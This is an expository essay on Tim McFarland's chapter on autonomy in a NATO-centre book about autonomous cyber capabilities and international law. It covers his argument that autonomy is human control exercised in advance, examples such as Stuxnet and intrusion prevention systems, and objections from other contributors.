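# Tim McFarland's "The Concept of Autonomy" in Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law

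## The chapter, its author and the book

"The Concept of Autonomy" is by Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland in Australia. It is the second of thirteen chapters in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a study of how international law applies to software that attacks or defends computer networks without a person steering it as it runs. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia, published the book. McFarland argues that autonomy in software is a way for people to control a system in advance, not an absence of human control.

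Most of the other contributors are lawyers, and the meaning of "autonomous" matters to their questions. They ask, for instance, whether a State breaches another State's sovereignty when its software does something nobody intended, or whether a commander is responsible for what a program did. McFarland's job was to explain what autonomous cyber capabilities are.

### The Tallinn centre and its project

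NATO announced at the time that seven member nations had signed the centre's founding documents and planned for a staff of 30. By 2023, every NATO member and eight partner nations sponsored it, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2023). The sponsors staff and fund the centre. It receives no money from the NATO budget and is outside the NATO command structure, as the Estonian Defence Forces note in *NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence*.

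A legal notice at the front of the book attributes the opinions to the individual authors and warns that NATO, the centre and any government may hold different ones, so the book is not NATO policy even though NATO's name is on the cover. The centre's legal publications still carry some weight. Member states routinely refer to them, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *How NATO-accredited Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence Advances Legal Interoperability* (2025), though that command coordinates the work of such centres and is not a neutral source.

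The project began with a working paper that the centre published in 2019 under the same title as the later book. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at Queensland who had served on Estonian delegations to arms control meetings, wrote it with Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga, a legal researcher at the centre. The exploratory paper outlined several conceptions of autonomy and identified legal questions that needed more work. One concerned intent, which matters to the rule against intervention in another State's affairs and, as *mens rea* (the guilty state of mind), to legal responsibility. Another was whether a system could judge an attack's severity and take precautions before responding. Naagel had the idea for a book on the subject, and Liivoja and Väljataga edited it.

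The book opens with the editors' introduction and then divides into three parts.

| Part | Chapter | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Introduction) | 1 | Väljataga and Liivoja | The state of the debate and the book's aims |
| Concepts and Frameworks | 2 | McFarland | The concept of autonomy |
| | 3 | Tammet | The technology of cyber defence |
| | 4 | Trusilo and Burri | Ethical evaluation of software systems |
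| | 5 | Deeks | Democratic accountability |
| | 6 | Lewis | Preconditions for applying international law |
| International Legal Obligations | 7 | Schmitt | Sovereignty and intervention |
| | 8 | Margulies | Proportionality and precautions |
| | 9 | Jensen | Precautions in armed conflict |
| | 10 | Tattersall and Copeland | Legal review of new capabilities |
| International Legal Responsibility | 11 | Haataja | Attribution of conduct to States |
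| | 12 | Jain | Individual responsibility for war crimes |
| | 13 | Buchan and Tsagourias | Responsibility of commanders |

Five of these chapters (by Deeks, Schmitt, Margulies, Jensen, and Buchan and Tsagourias) also appeared in slightly different form in the journal *International Law Studies* in 2020, but McFarland's did not.

The editors set out four propositions as common ground. States want autonomous capabilities because software can outdo people in speed, precision or the analysis of large datasets. Having a person check every step would remove that advantage. The decision to use a particular capability in particular circumstances is still a human judgment, and individuals can bear responsibility for the consequences. These propositions are uncomfortable together because they hold people responsible for software that nobody can follow closely enough to correct as it runs.

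International law places its obligations on States, organisations and people, so the editors, Liivoja and Väljataga, ask whether these parties can comply while using an autonomous system. Critics of military autonomy often ask instead whether the system itself can comply. The editors think the hardest cases come from defence. A State usually builds an offensive tool for one operation, and its lawyers can study the target and the likely effects beforehand. A defensive system that reaches into an adversary's network has to identify the threat, find its source and choose a response, perhaps without anyone knowing in advance whether the incident will fall under the law of war or the law of peacetime.

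### Two debates on separate tracks

The book was prompted by how little exchange there had been between lawyers' discussions of cyber operations and of autonomous weapons. Both discussions had gone on for years, and they involve much of the same technology and law.

The main forum for the weapons debate is the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The treaty's parties began with informal week-long meetings in 2014 and created the formal group in late 2016, as Vignard recounts in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. The group's 2018 report asks States that develop autonomous weapons to consider safeguards against hacking and false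 data, which treats the network as a weak point in a weapon. But the group, in the editors' words, "studiously avoided" the possibility that software might itself be the weapon.

The editors' second piece of evidence that autonomy in cyber operations has been overlooked is the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which expressly excludes cyber systems. This evidence is weaker, because the drafters saw the connection but put off dealing with it. People familiar with the drafting told Vignard that the department urgently needed a policy on robotic systems, and that the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed it.

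The standard reference on the cyber side is *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to Defense Daily, nineteen international law experts wrote it and the Tallinn centre led the work. Michael Schmitt, who contributed the chapter on sovereignty to the 2021 book, directed the project. Under the manual's definitions, both "software agents" and "worms" (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) can operate autonomously, but its experts did not examine the legal consequences. A UN working group on information security gave the subject similarly limited attention in 2019, when its chair noted in a summary that autonomous features might make technology less predictable and so create mistrust between States.

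Vignard's account suggests that much of the separation was institutional. UN discussion of information security began with a Russian-sponsored resolution in 1998. The expert groups that grew out of it had 15 to 25 member States and met in private, without observers, while the weapons meetings were open to outside experts and campaigners. States sent different officials to each, usually from different sections of their foreign ministries. The cyber groups had not discussed the two main topics of the weapons debate, legal review of new weapons and "meaningful human control" over their use.

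Stuxnet shows how poorly this division fits the technology. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010 in the industrial control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment facility. It needed human help to get into the facility's computers, but then manipulated data without real-time instructions from its makers. Stuxnet was therefore an autonomous cyber capability by the editors' definition, and arguably also the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on what counts as a weapon.

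The gap between the two debates has since narrowed, though more among scholars than among governments. In a later paper for the Tallinn centre, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa still found States silent on where autonomy and cyberspace overlap. However, Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) introduces weapons that select their own targets and software that autonomously targets an adversary's networks together, as parts of one legal problem.

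### Basic terms and the editors' definition

An autonomous cyber capability is software, sometimes together with hardware, that performs a significant cyber task without real-time human interaction. Stuxnet is one example, and a defensive program that detects and shuts out intruders by itself would be another.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* distinguishes embodied from disembodied systems. An embodied system, such as a robot or a drone, has a physical body. A disembodied system is software that acts only through computers and networks. The distinction concerns where a system acts and has little to do with its sophistication, since software controls both kinds. McFarland can therefore apply to software an account of autonomy that he first developed for machines.

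International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Among other things, it requires those who plan attacks to take precautions that reduce harm to civilians. The book also covers other bodies of law, because most cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where rules on sovereignty, intervention and State responsibility apply instead. States have confirmed that existing international law covers both cyber operations and autonomous weapons, but the contributors have to work out how it applies.

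The editors deliberately set a low bar for autonomy. A system operates autonomously if it can perform some task "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator", a definition they took from the 2019 working paper. It doesn't require artificial intelligence or anything resembling a mind. Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree and is specific to each function. A program that searches a network for intruders unaided but waits for an analyst's approval before disconnecting a machine has a high degree of autonomy in detection and very little in response, so no single label would be accurate for the whole program.

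The editors chose such a broad definition to cover as many legal problems as possible, including those raised by ordinary software and not only those people associate with human-like machine intelligence. The drawback is that many unremarkable programs qualify. Stroppa later adopted the definition word for word as her starting point.

### Tim McFarland

McFarland earned a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in information technology before he studied law, according to *Tim McFarland*, his author page on Fifteen Eighty Four, the Cambridge University Press blog. His list of works at the University of Queensland begins with two 1995 conference papers, written with Simon Hill, on ways to control a robot arm. One compares fuzzy control, which relies on graded rules of thumb, with computed-torque control, which relies on a mathematical model of the arm. The 2021 chapter draws a similar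 contrast between software that needs a detailed model of its task and software that can work without one.

He later worked in the international humanitarian law department of the Australian Red Cross and completed a doctorate at Melbourne Law School. His thesis examined the legal implications of using increasingly autonomous weapons in armed conflict, according to *Tim McFarland*, a contributor's note from the International Committee of the Red Cross. After a research post at the University of New South Wales, within the Australian Defence Force Academy, he joined Queensland's Law and the Future of War group. The group has received Australian Government money through a defence research centre for autonomous systems, according to *Eve Massingham*, a Lowy Institute note on one of the group's members. Liivoja, an editor of the book, leads the group. The editors' introduction also cites McFarland's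 chapter in support of its own definition, so the agreement between the introduction and the chapter about autonomy should not count as two independent findings.

Two of McFarland's earlier works matter most for the chapter. He acknowledges in a footnote that he adapted parts of it from "Factors Shaping the Legal Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Military Systems", his 2015 article about robotic control systems in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The other work is his book *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Cambridge University Press, 2020). Its third chapter, "Understanding Weapon Autonomy", had already described autonomy as a form of control over a machine. McFarland also wrote with Tim McCormack in 2014 on whether the developers of autonomous weapons can be liable for war crimes, and in 2018 he wrote a briefing paper on how to define such weapons.

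None of this makes McFarland an advocate of autonomous weapons. In March 2021 he published *Autonomous Weapons and The Jus Ad Bellum*, a post on the law that governs when States may resort to force. The site that carried it introduced it as a warning that autonomous weapons could do more harm than good to international peace.

His later articles continue with questions that the chapter raises. "Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks" appeared in 2022, and three more followed in 2023. One is on trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence, one treats compliance with humanitarian law as a problem of optimisation under constraints, and one, written with Zena Assaad, is on how to conduct a legal review of a weapon that continues to learn in the field. The publication list in the University of Queensland's *Dr Tim McFarland* ends in 2023. He has also explained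 his view of autonomy in a podcast interview, Gaeta and Jain's *What does autonomy mean in the context of lethal autonomous weapons*. Jain wrote the book's chapter on war crimes.

### The task of the chapter

McFarland argues that much of the confusion in the debate about regulation arises because writers apply different tests for calling a system "autonomous", often without stating them, and their analyses then diverge. Some reserve the word for systems that adapt their own behaviour, others use it for anything above a certain level of complexity, and others for systems with some independence from their operators. A lawyer who reads all three may think they disagree about the law when they are discussing different kinds of system.

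McFarland begins with what developers are trying to build and the techniques they use, and then asks which features of the result matter to a lawyer. He takes this approach instead of proposing another test for autonomy because, he points out, scientists and engineers chose the word, not lawyers or philosophers, and they used it to describe something they wanted their systems to be able to do. The technical part takes up more than half of the chapter's 24 pages. Shorter parts then deal with autonomy as a property of a system and with how people and software divide the work.

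McFarland keeps the discussion abstract. He uses firewalls, worms and an autonomous aircraft as examples, but does not focus on any one product or programming technique. The methods that make software autonomous change quickly, and he wanted legal reasoning based on his account to remain usable when they do.

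## McFarland's argument that autonomy is a form of control

McFarland uses "control" over software to mean every measure people take to determine what a program does. They can take these measures while the program runs, as a pilot does when steering a remotely piloted aircraft by its camera feed, or beforehand, through design, programming and settings. Autonomous software relies mostly or wholly on the measures people took beforehand. A person who starts such a program gives up most of the chance to steer it but, in McFarland's view, does not give up control.

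McFarland's 2020 book begins with electromechanical systems in general, covers adaptive and "intelligent" control, and then turns to how soldiers and autonomous systems share tasks. His 2021 chapter in Väljataga and Liivoja follows much the same order. He keeps the reasoning from his work on machines and many definitions from robotics, and adds examples from computer networks.

### A program and its environment

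"Autonomous" means self-governing, and McFarland divides this idea into two parts. The first is that the system generates the rules by which it operates, which concerns its relationship with its environment. The second is that nobody else generates those rules for it, which concerns its relationship with its operator. He discusses them separately because both have caused confusion in the debate about military systems.

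To explain how an autonomous system controls its environment, McFarland starts from a 2018 account by Hussein Abbass, Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid. Such a system needs an encoded goal, some way of sensing its surroundings, some way of changing them, and a means of choosing the change that best serves the goal. It chooses by comparing what it senses with what the goal requires. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does all of this. If its thermometer reads 17, it switches the heating on, and it switches the heating off when the temperature reaches 20.

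He also draws on Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1990s definition of a software agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", which he restates as pursuing a task that the operator wants done. To a 1991 engineering definition of autonomous controllers, he adds the words "on behalf of the operator" in square brackets. Both changes are reasonable for software whose goals come from the people who build or run it. But they write the operator's purpose into the definition of autonomy, and his later conclusion that autonomous software serves its operator's purpose depends partly on them.

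This account sets no minimum threshold for autonomy. The thermostat counts as autonomous, and so does James Watt's centrifugal governor of about 1788, which kept a steam engine running at a steady speed. Some writers add the land mine, since it "selects" and "attacks" whatever sets off its trigger. McFarland accepts that simple devices count, and he rejects the common view that objective criteria separate autonomous systems from merely automated ones. He treats self-management as an ability that systems have to different degrees.

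People seldom call a thermostat autonomous, though. McFarland explains that they tend to use the word when nobody can reasonably foresee the exact sequence of steps a system will take. The operator sets the goal in advance and leaves the system to select among the responses it is capable of. Cyber reasoning systems, for example, find, exploit and repair flaws in programs without human help. This observation is about usage and isn't part of his definition, but a lawyer can use it to identify the systems that regulators worry about, which McFarland says are also his main concern.

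### A program and its operator

Engineers have often described autonomy in ways that suggest nobody is in charge. In a 2008 report on military robots, Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney defined it as a capacity to operate "without any form of external control" once someone has activated the machine. McFarland thinks that phrase should mean only that the operator does not interact with the machine while it works. He finds a more succinct version in a survey of human-robot interaction by Michael Goodrich and Alan Schultz, who call a system highly autonomous if people can neglect it for a long time.

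McFarland defines autonomy as a system's ability to behave as its operator wishes, or to reach goals its operator gave it, without needing continuing instructions from outside. He writes that the relationship between person and software "is not severed, it is only modified".

McFarland supports this with an account of how computers work. Practically every computer, from a laptop to the control unit of an industrial plant, is a stored-program machine, which executes instructions held in its memory. It cannot choose to reject a program or skip an instruction, and if it appears to do either, another instruction produced that result. McFarland includes this elementary material because participants in the regulatory debate keep writing about systems with a capacity for "choice" or for "truly autonomous" operation.

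He then imagines a cyber weapon. Its developers store in it a description of a type of database that holds an adversary's sensitive information, and a procedure for damaging such databases. The weapon scans a network until it finds a system that matches the description, then connects and does the damage. According to McFarland, the developers chose the targets when they wrote the description and the condition for attacking, and the weapon stores that decision until something triggers it. The weapon seems to pick its own targets only because the trigger comes from the network and not from a person at a keyboard.

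In the example, deciding what sort of thing to attack and recognising an instance of it happen separately, whereas a human attacker would normally combine them. Only the recognition happens while the weapon runs, and the developers may never learn which particular machines matched.

Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems show how the same structure grows more complex. A firewall examines traffic at the edge of a network and allows or blocks it according to programmed requirements. It works unattended for long periods, and many users do not know they have one, so it is autonomous in McFarland's sense. But its task hardly changes, and he puts it outside the class of systems that interest regulators. An intrusion prevention system may contain a firewall. It can also assess whether network activity is malicious, reconfigure the firewall to block it, and repair some of the damage, such as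 by removing infected attachments from email. It has to select among possible responses, and it may meet situations that its designers described only in general terms. McFarland regards both products as sets of instructions that people wrote, which differ in how much those people left for the program to determine.

### The Pentagon's definition and Directive 3000.09

McFarland also relies on a definition that he attributes to the US Department of Defense. It describes autonomy as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. He stresses that autonomy belongs to particular actions, not to a whole system, and that people have set limits on it. In a footnote, he cites the source as Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The policy excludes cyber systems, but he argues that the abstract notion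 applies equally well to pure software and software-driven hardware.

The sentence's wording comes from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), not from the directive, which appeared four months later. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines "autonomous weapon system" and several related terms but never defines autonomy. McFarland cites the Board's report elsewhere in the chapter, so he probably confused the two documents.

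The correction gives the definition slightly less authority. The board is an advisory committee, and its report includes a notice that its statements do not necessarily represent the department's position. The board also wrote the report to encourage wider use of autonomy. Just after the definition, it complains that the word makes some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, and that such fears hold back adoption. On the other hand, McFarland no longer needs to explain why he borrowed from a policy that excludes his subject. He still has to extend the definition to software, though, because the board was writing mainly about unmanned vehicles.

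The terms the directive does define fit McFarland's account less comfortably. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which reissued the policy, added that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. The imaginary database weapon carries only a description of a type. If the directive covered cyber weapons, this one would count as selecting its own targets under it, whereas McFarland holds that the developers selected them. The two accounts agree on what the weapon does. They differ because McFarland traces the behaviour back to its human cause, while the department wants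 to know which weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

The 2023 text still excludes cyber, in slightly broader terms. The 2012 version excluded "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", while the 2023 text excludes all autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". It still does not define autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

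### Software that changes its own rules

The database weapon is an easy case because a person wrote the rule it follows. People who fear that a military system will choose the wrong target are usually thinking of software that does things nobody explicitly programmed. A cyber weapon may need to behave this way because it faces adversaries who learn and adapt, on networks that may be damaged or defended in unexpected ways, with no operator available to correct it.

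Adaptive algorithms change their own lower-level rules when conditions change, while keeping the same goal. McFarland cites military radars that adjust to changing background noise and interference so that the noise does not hide targets and false alarms stay at a constant rate. He also cites viruses with polymorphic code, which rewrites itself without changing its core function so that security software looking for the earlier version misses the new one. At any given moment, the operator may not know exactly which rules the system is following. But a person wrote the higher-level logic that generates those rules, and McFarland takes that logic to represent the operator's intent.

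This method works only if the designer knows enough about the task, the environment and the likely disturbances to model them mathematically. Otherwise, developers can train the software. They supply data representing situations it might meet, along with the responses they want, and training produces a procedure that generalises to situations outside the data. Neural networks are the best-known technique, and McFarland also mentions fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms. The developers of a trained system choose the data, the desired responses and the training method but, unlike the developers of the database weapon, they do not write the resulting rule themselves.

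With online learning, a system's rules can keep changing after the developers have finished their work and the operator has started the program. The software records how it performed at earlier tasks and uses this information to adjust how it handles later ones. McFarland calls this a considerably more ambitious technique, suited to situations too uncertain for anyone to specify the best procedure beforehand.

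McFarland nevertheless gives the same answer as he does for adaptive algorithms. The operator wanted a system that would learn, so the system is behaving as intended when it generates new rules by learning. He writes that the learning process "must be considered to represent the operator's intent".

There is a good practical argument for treating learned rules as carrying the operator's intent. An organisation deploys a learning system because it wants rules that its own staff could not have written, so it would be odd if it could then disown those rules because its staff had not written them. Still, the earlier claim that a stored-program computer executes its instructions states a fact about machines, while the claim that a learned rule "must be considered" to carry the operator's intent is a proposal about how lawyers should treat that fact. An operator can intend a system to learn without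 intending every rule it learns.

### Stuxnet and the unmanned aircraft

McFarland also supports his argument with the way armed forces work. A cyber weapon is one tool within a larger operation. Commanders set its goals and constraints, intelligence staff study the target, and its use has to fit with what other units are doing. He illustrates this with Stuxnet, the worm that disabled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility.

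Stuxnet's makers could not rely on an internet connection inside the plant, so they put all of the worm's logic into its code. They had to exercise any control over its behaviour there beforehand. Researchers at the security company Symantec analysed the worm and outlined how the attack might have happened. Each industrial controller of the targeted kind is configured differently, so the attackers would first have needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or an early version of the worm may have stolen. They would then have built a replica of the plant's control equipment to test their code. They also compromised two digital certificates, which make software look trustworthy, perhaps by having someone enter the offices of two neighbouring companies. Finally, someone had to carry the worm into the facility, possibly a contractor who did not know he had it. Symantec thought the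 full cycle might have taken six months and five to ten core developers, plus many other people in quality assurance and management.

These figures were reconstructed from the code, and McFarland presents them only as a plausible degree of human involvement. They make it hard to call Stuxnet independent of the people behind it, who chose its target and rehearsed the attack. The figures are weaker evidence that those people could foresee what Stuxnet would do on every computer it reached.

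McFarland discusses Stuxnet alongside a passage by William Boothby, a writer on the law of targeting, about an autonomous aircraft that searches for targets. Somebody decides which area the aircraft will search and when, and where and for how long it may loiter. Others choose and fuse the weapons. The designers or mission planners prescribe how closely an object must match a target before the aircraft recognises it as one. Somebody also fuels the aircraft, which limits how long it can stay in the air.

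McFarland assumes that people would perform analogous tasks for autonomous software. Most of Boothby's list does apply to software. A programmer can restrict a worm to certain networks or dates, much as a flight planner restricts an aircraft to an area and a period, and can set how exact a match the worm requires. Fuel is the exception. An aircraft comes down when its tanks are empty, whatever its software does, but a program that copies itself has no equivalent limit unless its developers think to write one. Väljataga and Liivoja observe in their introduction that a cyber capability spreads easily, quickly and at minimal cost.

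McFarland follows these examples with the Defense Science Board's general statement that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", which raises a similar difficulty. The statement is easy to accept for a drone with a radio link. But it is true of Stuxnet inside a disconnected plant only if supervision includes work that people finished before the worm arrived, which is what McFarland wants to show.

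### The case against sorting systems into classes

Lawyers and policy writers often sort systems into automatic, automated and autonomous. An automatic device does a simple, well-defined task and may respond to events in preset ways. An automated system, such as a telephone support line that handles a limited range of queries, follows more complex rules. An autonomous system goes further in some respect, but writers disagree about which. Some divide autonomous systems further into semi-autonomous ones, which need human involvement in some functions, and fully autonomous ones, which need none once activated. They differ over whether "fully autonomous" means that a person cannot intervene or merely that nobody has to.

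McFarland objects that a single label has to summarise things that vary separately. One could rank systems by how much they interact with people or by how complex they are, but each ranking captures only one aspect of autonomy. Autonomy also varies by function, as in the editors' definition, so a cyber weapon might locate and identify targets unaided but need confirmation before attacking them.

Human guidance takes different forms, too. Software might list options for a person to choose from, recommend one, begin to act while letting the operator override it, or finish the job and report afterwards. The person may be an operator, a distant supervisor or a collaborator who shares tasks with the software, and the person and the software may swap roles during an operation. The arrangement can also change from moment to moment. A program that runs unassisted in normal conditions might refer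 a decision to its operator when something unexpected happens.

Much of this comes from work on unmanned vehicles. The Defense Science Board reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had funded, and recommended abandoning such levels. It found that they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and that a system can be at several levels at once. The board was concerned with design, and wanted engineers to decide explicitly which tasks to give the computer and which to give the person. McFarland uses this finding to warn lawyers, who may want a class of systems to which a rule can apply.

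Just Security reported in 2026 that people still routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, but it recommended defining the labels more tightly rather than removing them. An approval procedure like the Pentagon's has to sort weapons somehow, because officials need to know which ones to send to senior reviewers. McFarland's criticism is more persuasive against a lawyer who infers from a label how a system will behave or who is responsible for it. He argues that the fact that software is autonomous shows only that its operator will be less directly involved in some or all of the task. A human team might have produced exactly the same outcome. An impressive ability doesn't prove that a system is autonomous either. Remotely piloted aircraft, for example, can stay over an area for very long periods while a pilot flies them throughout.

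According to McFarland, lawyers whose arguments depend on autonomy as such should take great care to describe it in a way that is both technically accurate and legally relevant. Alternatively, they can set the label aside and relate what the people and the software do to the conduct that the law regulates. For the cyber weapon that requests confirmation before attacking, a lawyer taking the second approach would ask who described the targets, what the person confirming each attack could see, and what the relevant rule requires of these people, without needing to decide whether the weapon is semi-autonomous.

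## Disputes over the definition

Three other contributors to the 2021 book disagree with parts of McFarland's account. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist who wrote the chapter on cyber defence technology, doubts that unpredictable behaviour separates autonomous software from other software. Daniel Trusilo and Thomas Burri, who wrote on ethical evaluation, think that some tests of autonomy made for robots do not suit software. A third problem, whether people who train a program intend what it later does, has become more pressing with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

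### Bugs, data and unpredictable programs

McFarland observes that people tend to call a system autonomous when nobody can reasonably foresee the exact steps it will take. Tammet objects that this is true of most non-trivial automated systems. Almost all of them contain bugs, so nobody can be certain what they will do next. Their behaviour also depends on input data, and nobody can predict that data or prepare for every combination of it. Systems that use machine learning are especially hard to predict, yet Tammet thinks they are typically not self-governing in any meaningful sense.

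McFarland also discusses a much stronger sense of "autonomous", in which a system could completely replace a human specialist, as a fully self-driving car would replace a driver. He concludes that any automated system is autonomous to some degree, but that none met this stronger standard when he wrote. Neither sense would help a lawyer decide which programs need special attention.

McFarland can answer that unpredictability is not part of his definition. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and regulators are interested in the higher end. Tammet may also have been working from an earlier draft. He quotes McFarland as writing that observers "lack the ability to precisely foresee" the steps, and Deeks quotes the same words in her chapter. In the published version, people are "not reasonably able" to foresee them, which sets a lower standard of foresight. The operator of a payroll program can reasonably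 expect it to calculate the pay without being certain that it has no bugs.

Tammet's own examples suggest that unpredictability and self-government are separate properties. Intrusion detection software compares network traffic with rules that experts have written, and one installation may produce millions of alerts a day. Researchers have trained programs to pick out the alerts that would interest a human analyst. Such a program's choices are hard to predict, but it only shows alerts to a person. Banks use software that automatically blocks suspicious outside machines, at a threshold that staff regularly adjust. Even if its rule is simple, the blocking software acts without human approval, so in McFarland's sense it has more autonomy in responding to threats.

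Part of the objection still holds, because McFarland gives no scale for measuring autonomy. A legislator who wanted to regulate only higher degrees of autonomy would have to decide where they begin.

Bugs also raise a problem for another part of McFarland's argument, although Tammet does not make this point. McFarland writes that everything an autonomous system does, apart from malfunctions and interference, results from instructions that people wrote. But a bug is usually an instruction that somebody wrote, and the computer executes it like any other. Tracing a program's behaviour back to its code therefore does not establish that the developers intended that behaviour.

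### Tests made for robots

Trusilo and Burri start from a checklist called the Schema, for identifying ethical problems in disaster relief robots and robotic weapons. It has 37 criteria, but an evaluator must first establish that the robot is autonomous by placing it on five axes: energy independence, independence of human control, interaction with the environment, learning, and mobility.

Energy independence is irrelevant to software, since a program has power whenever its host computer is running. Mobility has to mean migrating through a network, because software cannot physically move. The remaining criteria are independence of human control, interaction with the environment and learning. A system need not do well on every criterion, so a program that never learns can still count as autonomous.

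Trusilo and Burri partly accept McFarland's view that independence from an operator is a poor test of autonomy. They keep the criterion but give it a meaning close to his, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. On their reading, the operator sets the high-level goal and the system determines the low-level steps, which someone must have programmed or the system must have learned.

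Trusilo and Burri find the criterion useful because it excludes ordinary software. Adobe Photoshop can remove red eyes from a photograph at the click of a button, but it fails the test because it has no high-level goal. The criterion also gives McFarland a better answer to Tammet than the wording about foresight does, since Photoshop has bugs and handles pictures its developers never saw, yet isn't autonomous. However, the test does not sort programs by complexity, contrary to what Trusilo and Burri suggest, because even a thermostat has a goal and would arguably pass.

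Trusilo and Burri also disagree with McFarland about uncertainty. He associates autonomy with the ability to operate in uncertain conditions, and draws on Abbass, Scholz and Reid, who wrote that fairly simple automation is enough when nothing is uncertain. Trusilo and Burri drop this requirement for software. A robot may encounter ice or debris on its path, whereas cyberspace is more structured and offers fewer kinds of interaction. They worry that requiring the ability to handle uncertainty would exclude too many systems.

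McFarland is more convincing on the facts. Much of the uncertainty he describes comes from adversaries who learn and adapt, and networks have many of them. Trusilo and Burri themselves discuss automated responses that could trigger one another too quickly for a person to intervene. But they are designing an initial check to determine which systems get an ethical review. A broad check is sensible for that purpose, because a harmful program deserves a review even if its operators perfectly understand the network it runs on.

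They also avoid two words that McFarland takes from Abbass and his colleagues, "intent" and "awareness", because these might lead readers to think of software as a person. They cite Neil Richards and William Smart, who warn that the metaphors people use for robots will influence how robots are regulated. McFarland does define both terms technically, "awareness" as the ability to sense the environment and "intent" as a stored representation of the task the operator wants done.

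McFarland uses "intent" both for the goal stored in the software and for what the operator has in mind. The two can differ, as they do whenever a programmer makes a mistake. Using one word for both makes it easy to assume that software following its stored goal is doing what its operator wants. Trusilo and Burri do not make this criticism, but it supports their choice.

### Copies and boundaries

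Unlike a robot, software has no body to show roughly where the system begins and ends, and no parts that a manufacturer can mark with serial numbers. Trusilo and Burri point out that a program can hide inside a harmless program from another source and copy itself without an immediate command from the person who wrote it. Investigators may then struggle to find that person, and governments may be unable to monitor the program's spread even if they agree on rules.

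Copying does not refute McFarland's definition. Every identical copy has the same goal and limits, so the developers have set the behaviour of a thousand copies as much as that of one. They may no longer know where the copies are or be able to stop them, but McFarland uses "control" broadly enough to include having set the copies' behaviour.

Unclear system boundaries are harder for McFarland to deal with. Trusilo and Burri imagine software that commands a fleet of drone swarms along with their supply and surveillance systems, and ask how anyone would decide where a "system of systems" that exists entirely in cyberspace begins or ends. McFarland defines autonomy as an ability of a system, in relation to goals its operator gave it. Suppose two States run defensive programs that each treat the other's response as a new attack. Each program follows its developers' instructions, but no developer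 chose the escalation that results. McFarland could say that people controlled each program in advance, but it would be hard to argue that anyone controlled the exchange.

### Intending a process and intending an act

McFarland holds that, for software that learns, the learning process represents the operator's intent. This conflates intending a process, such as training a program on selected data so that it will protect a network, with intending a particular act that the program later performs. The developers may never have thought of that act.

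None of these chapters develops the distinction, but Tammet gives a good example. Several countries' armed forces are developing or starting to use software that isolates breached machines and switches to backups. Tammet says that some of these programs will "inevitably" shut down critical systems by mistake because of patterns they have learned incorrectly. The officers who deploy the software to protect the network may know that it will sometimes make this kind of mistake, but they do not intend to disable their own critical systems.

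McFarland could reply that he claims only the first kind of intention. He concludes that the developers intended the process of generating rules, and that software cannot, at least for legal purposes, be the root cause of its own behaviour in the sense that a person can. On that reading, the shutdown still has human causes, and nobody can dismiss it as the software's own decision. But intending a process does not necessarily mean intending everything it produces. Someone who uses a method that sometimes fails accepts a risk of failure, which is different from wanting it to fail. McFarland's phrase "the operator's intent" obscures that difference.

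### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The best evidence available to the book's contributors came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Tammet and Haataja both describe it. More than 100 teams registered, 28 entered the qualifying event, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each finalist entered a cyber reasoning system, which had to find and repair flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, keep its own programs working, and exploit flaws in its opponents' programs. The final ran for nearly twelve hours on an isolated network, and no human could intervene.

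The systems had to decide which programs to patch, which opponents to attack, and how to divide their computing resources. Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It adjusted the probability cut-off for deploying a patch as the situation changed, whereas a simpler system might have kept the cut-off fixed. Haataja cites the developers' account that they were "often surprised" by Mayhem's decisions about whether to patch a flaw.

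This kind of surprise is compatible with McFarland's argument, and Haataja adopts his definition. Mayhem's developers had programmed its goal and the techniques available to it, but they did not know which technique it would use at a given moment. Their opponents had agreed to take part, and the isolated network kept the attacks from reaching anyone else. The developers could therefore be surprised by what Mayhem did and still have no reason to disown it.

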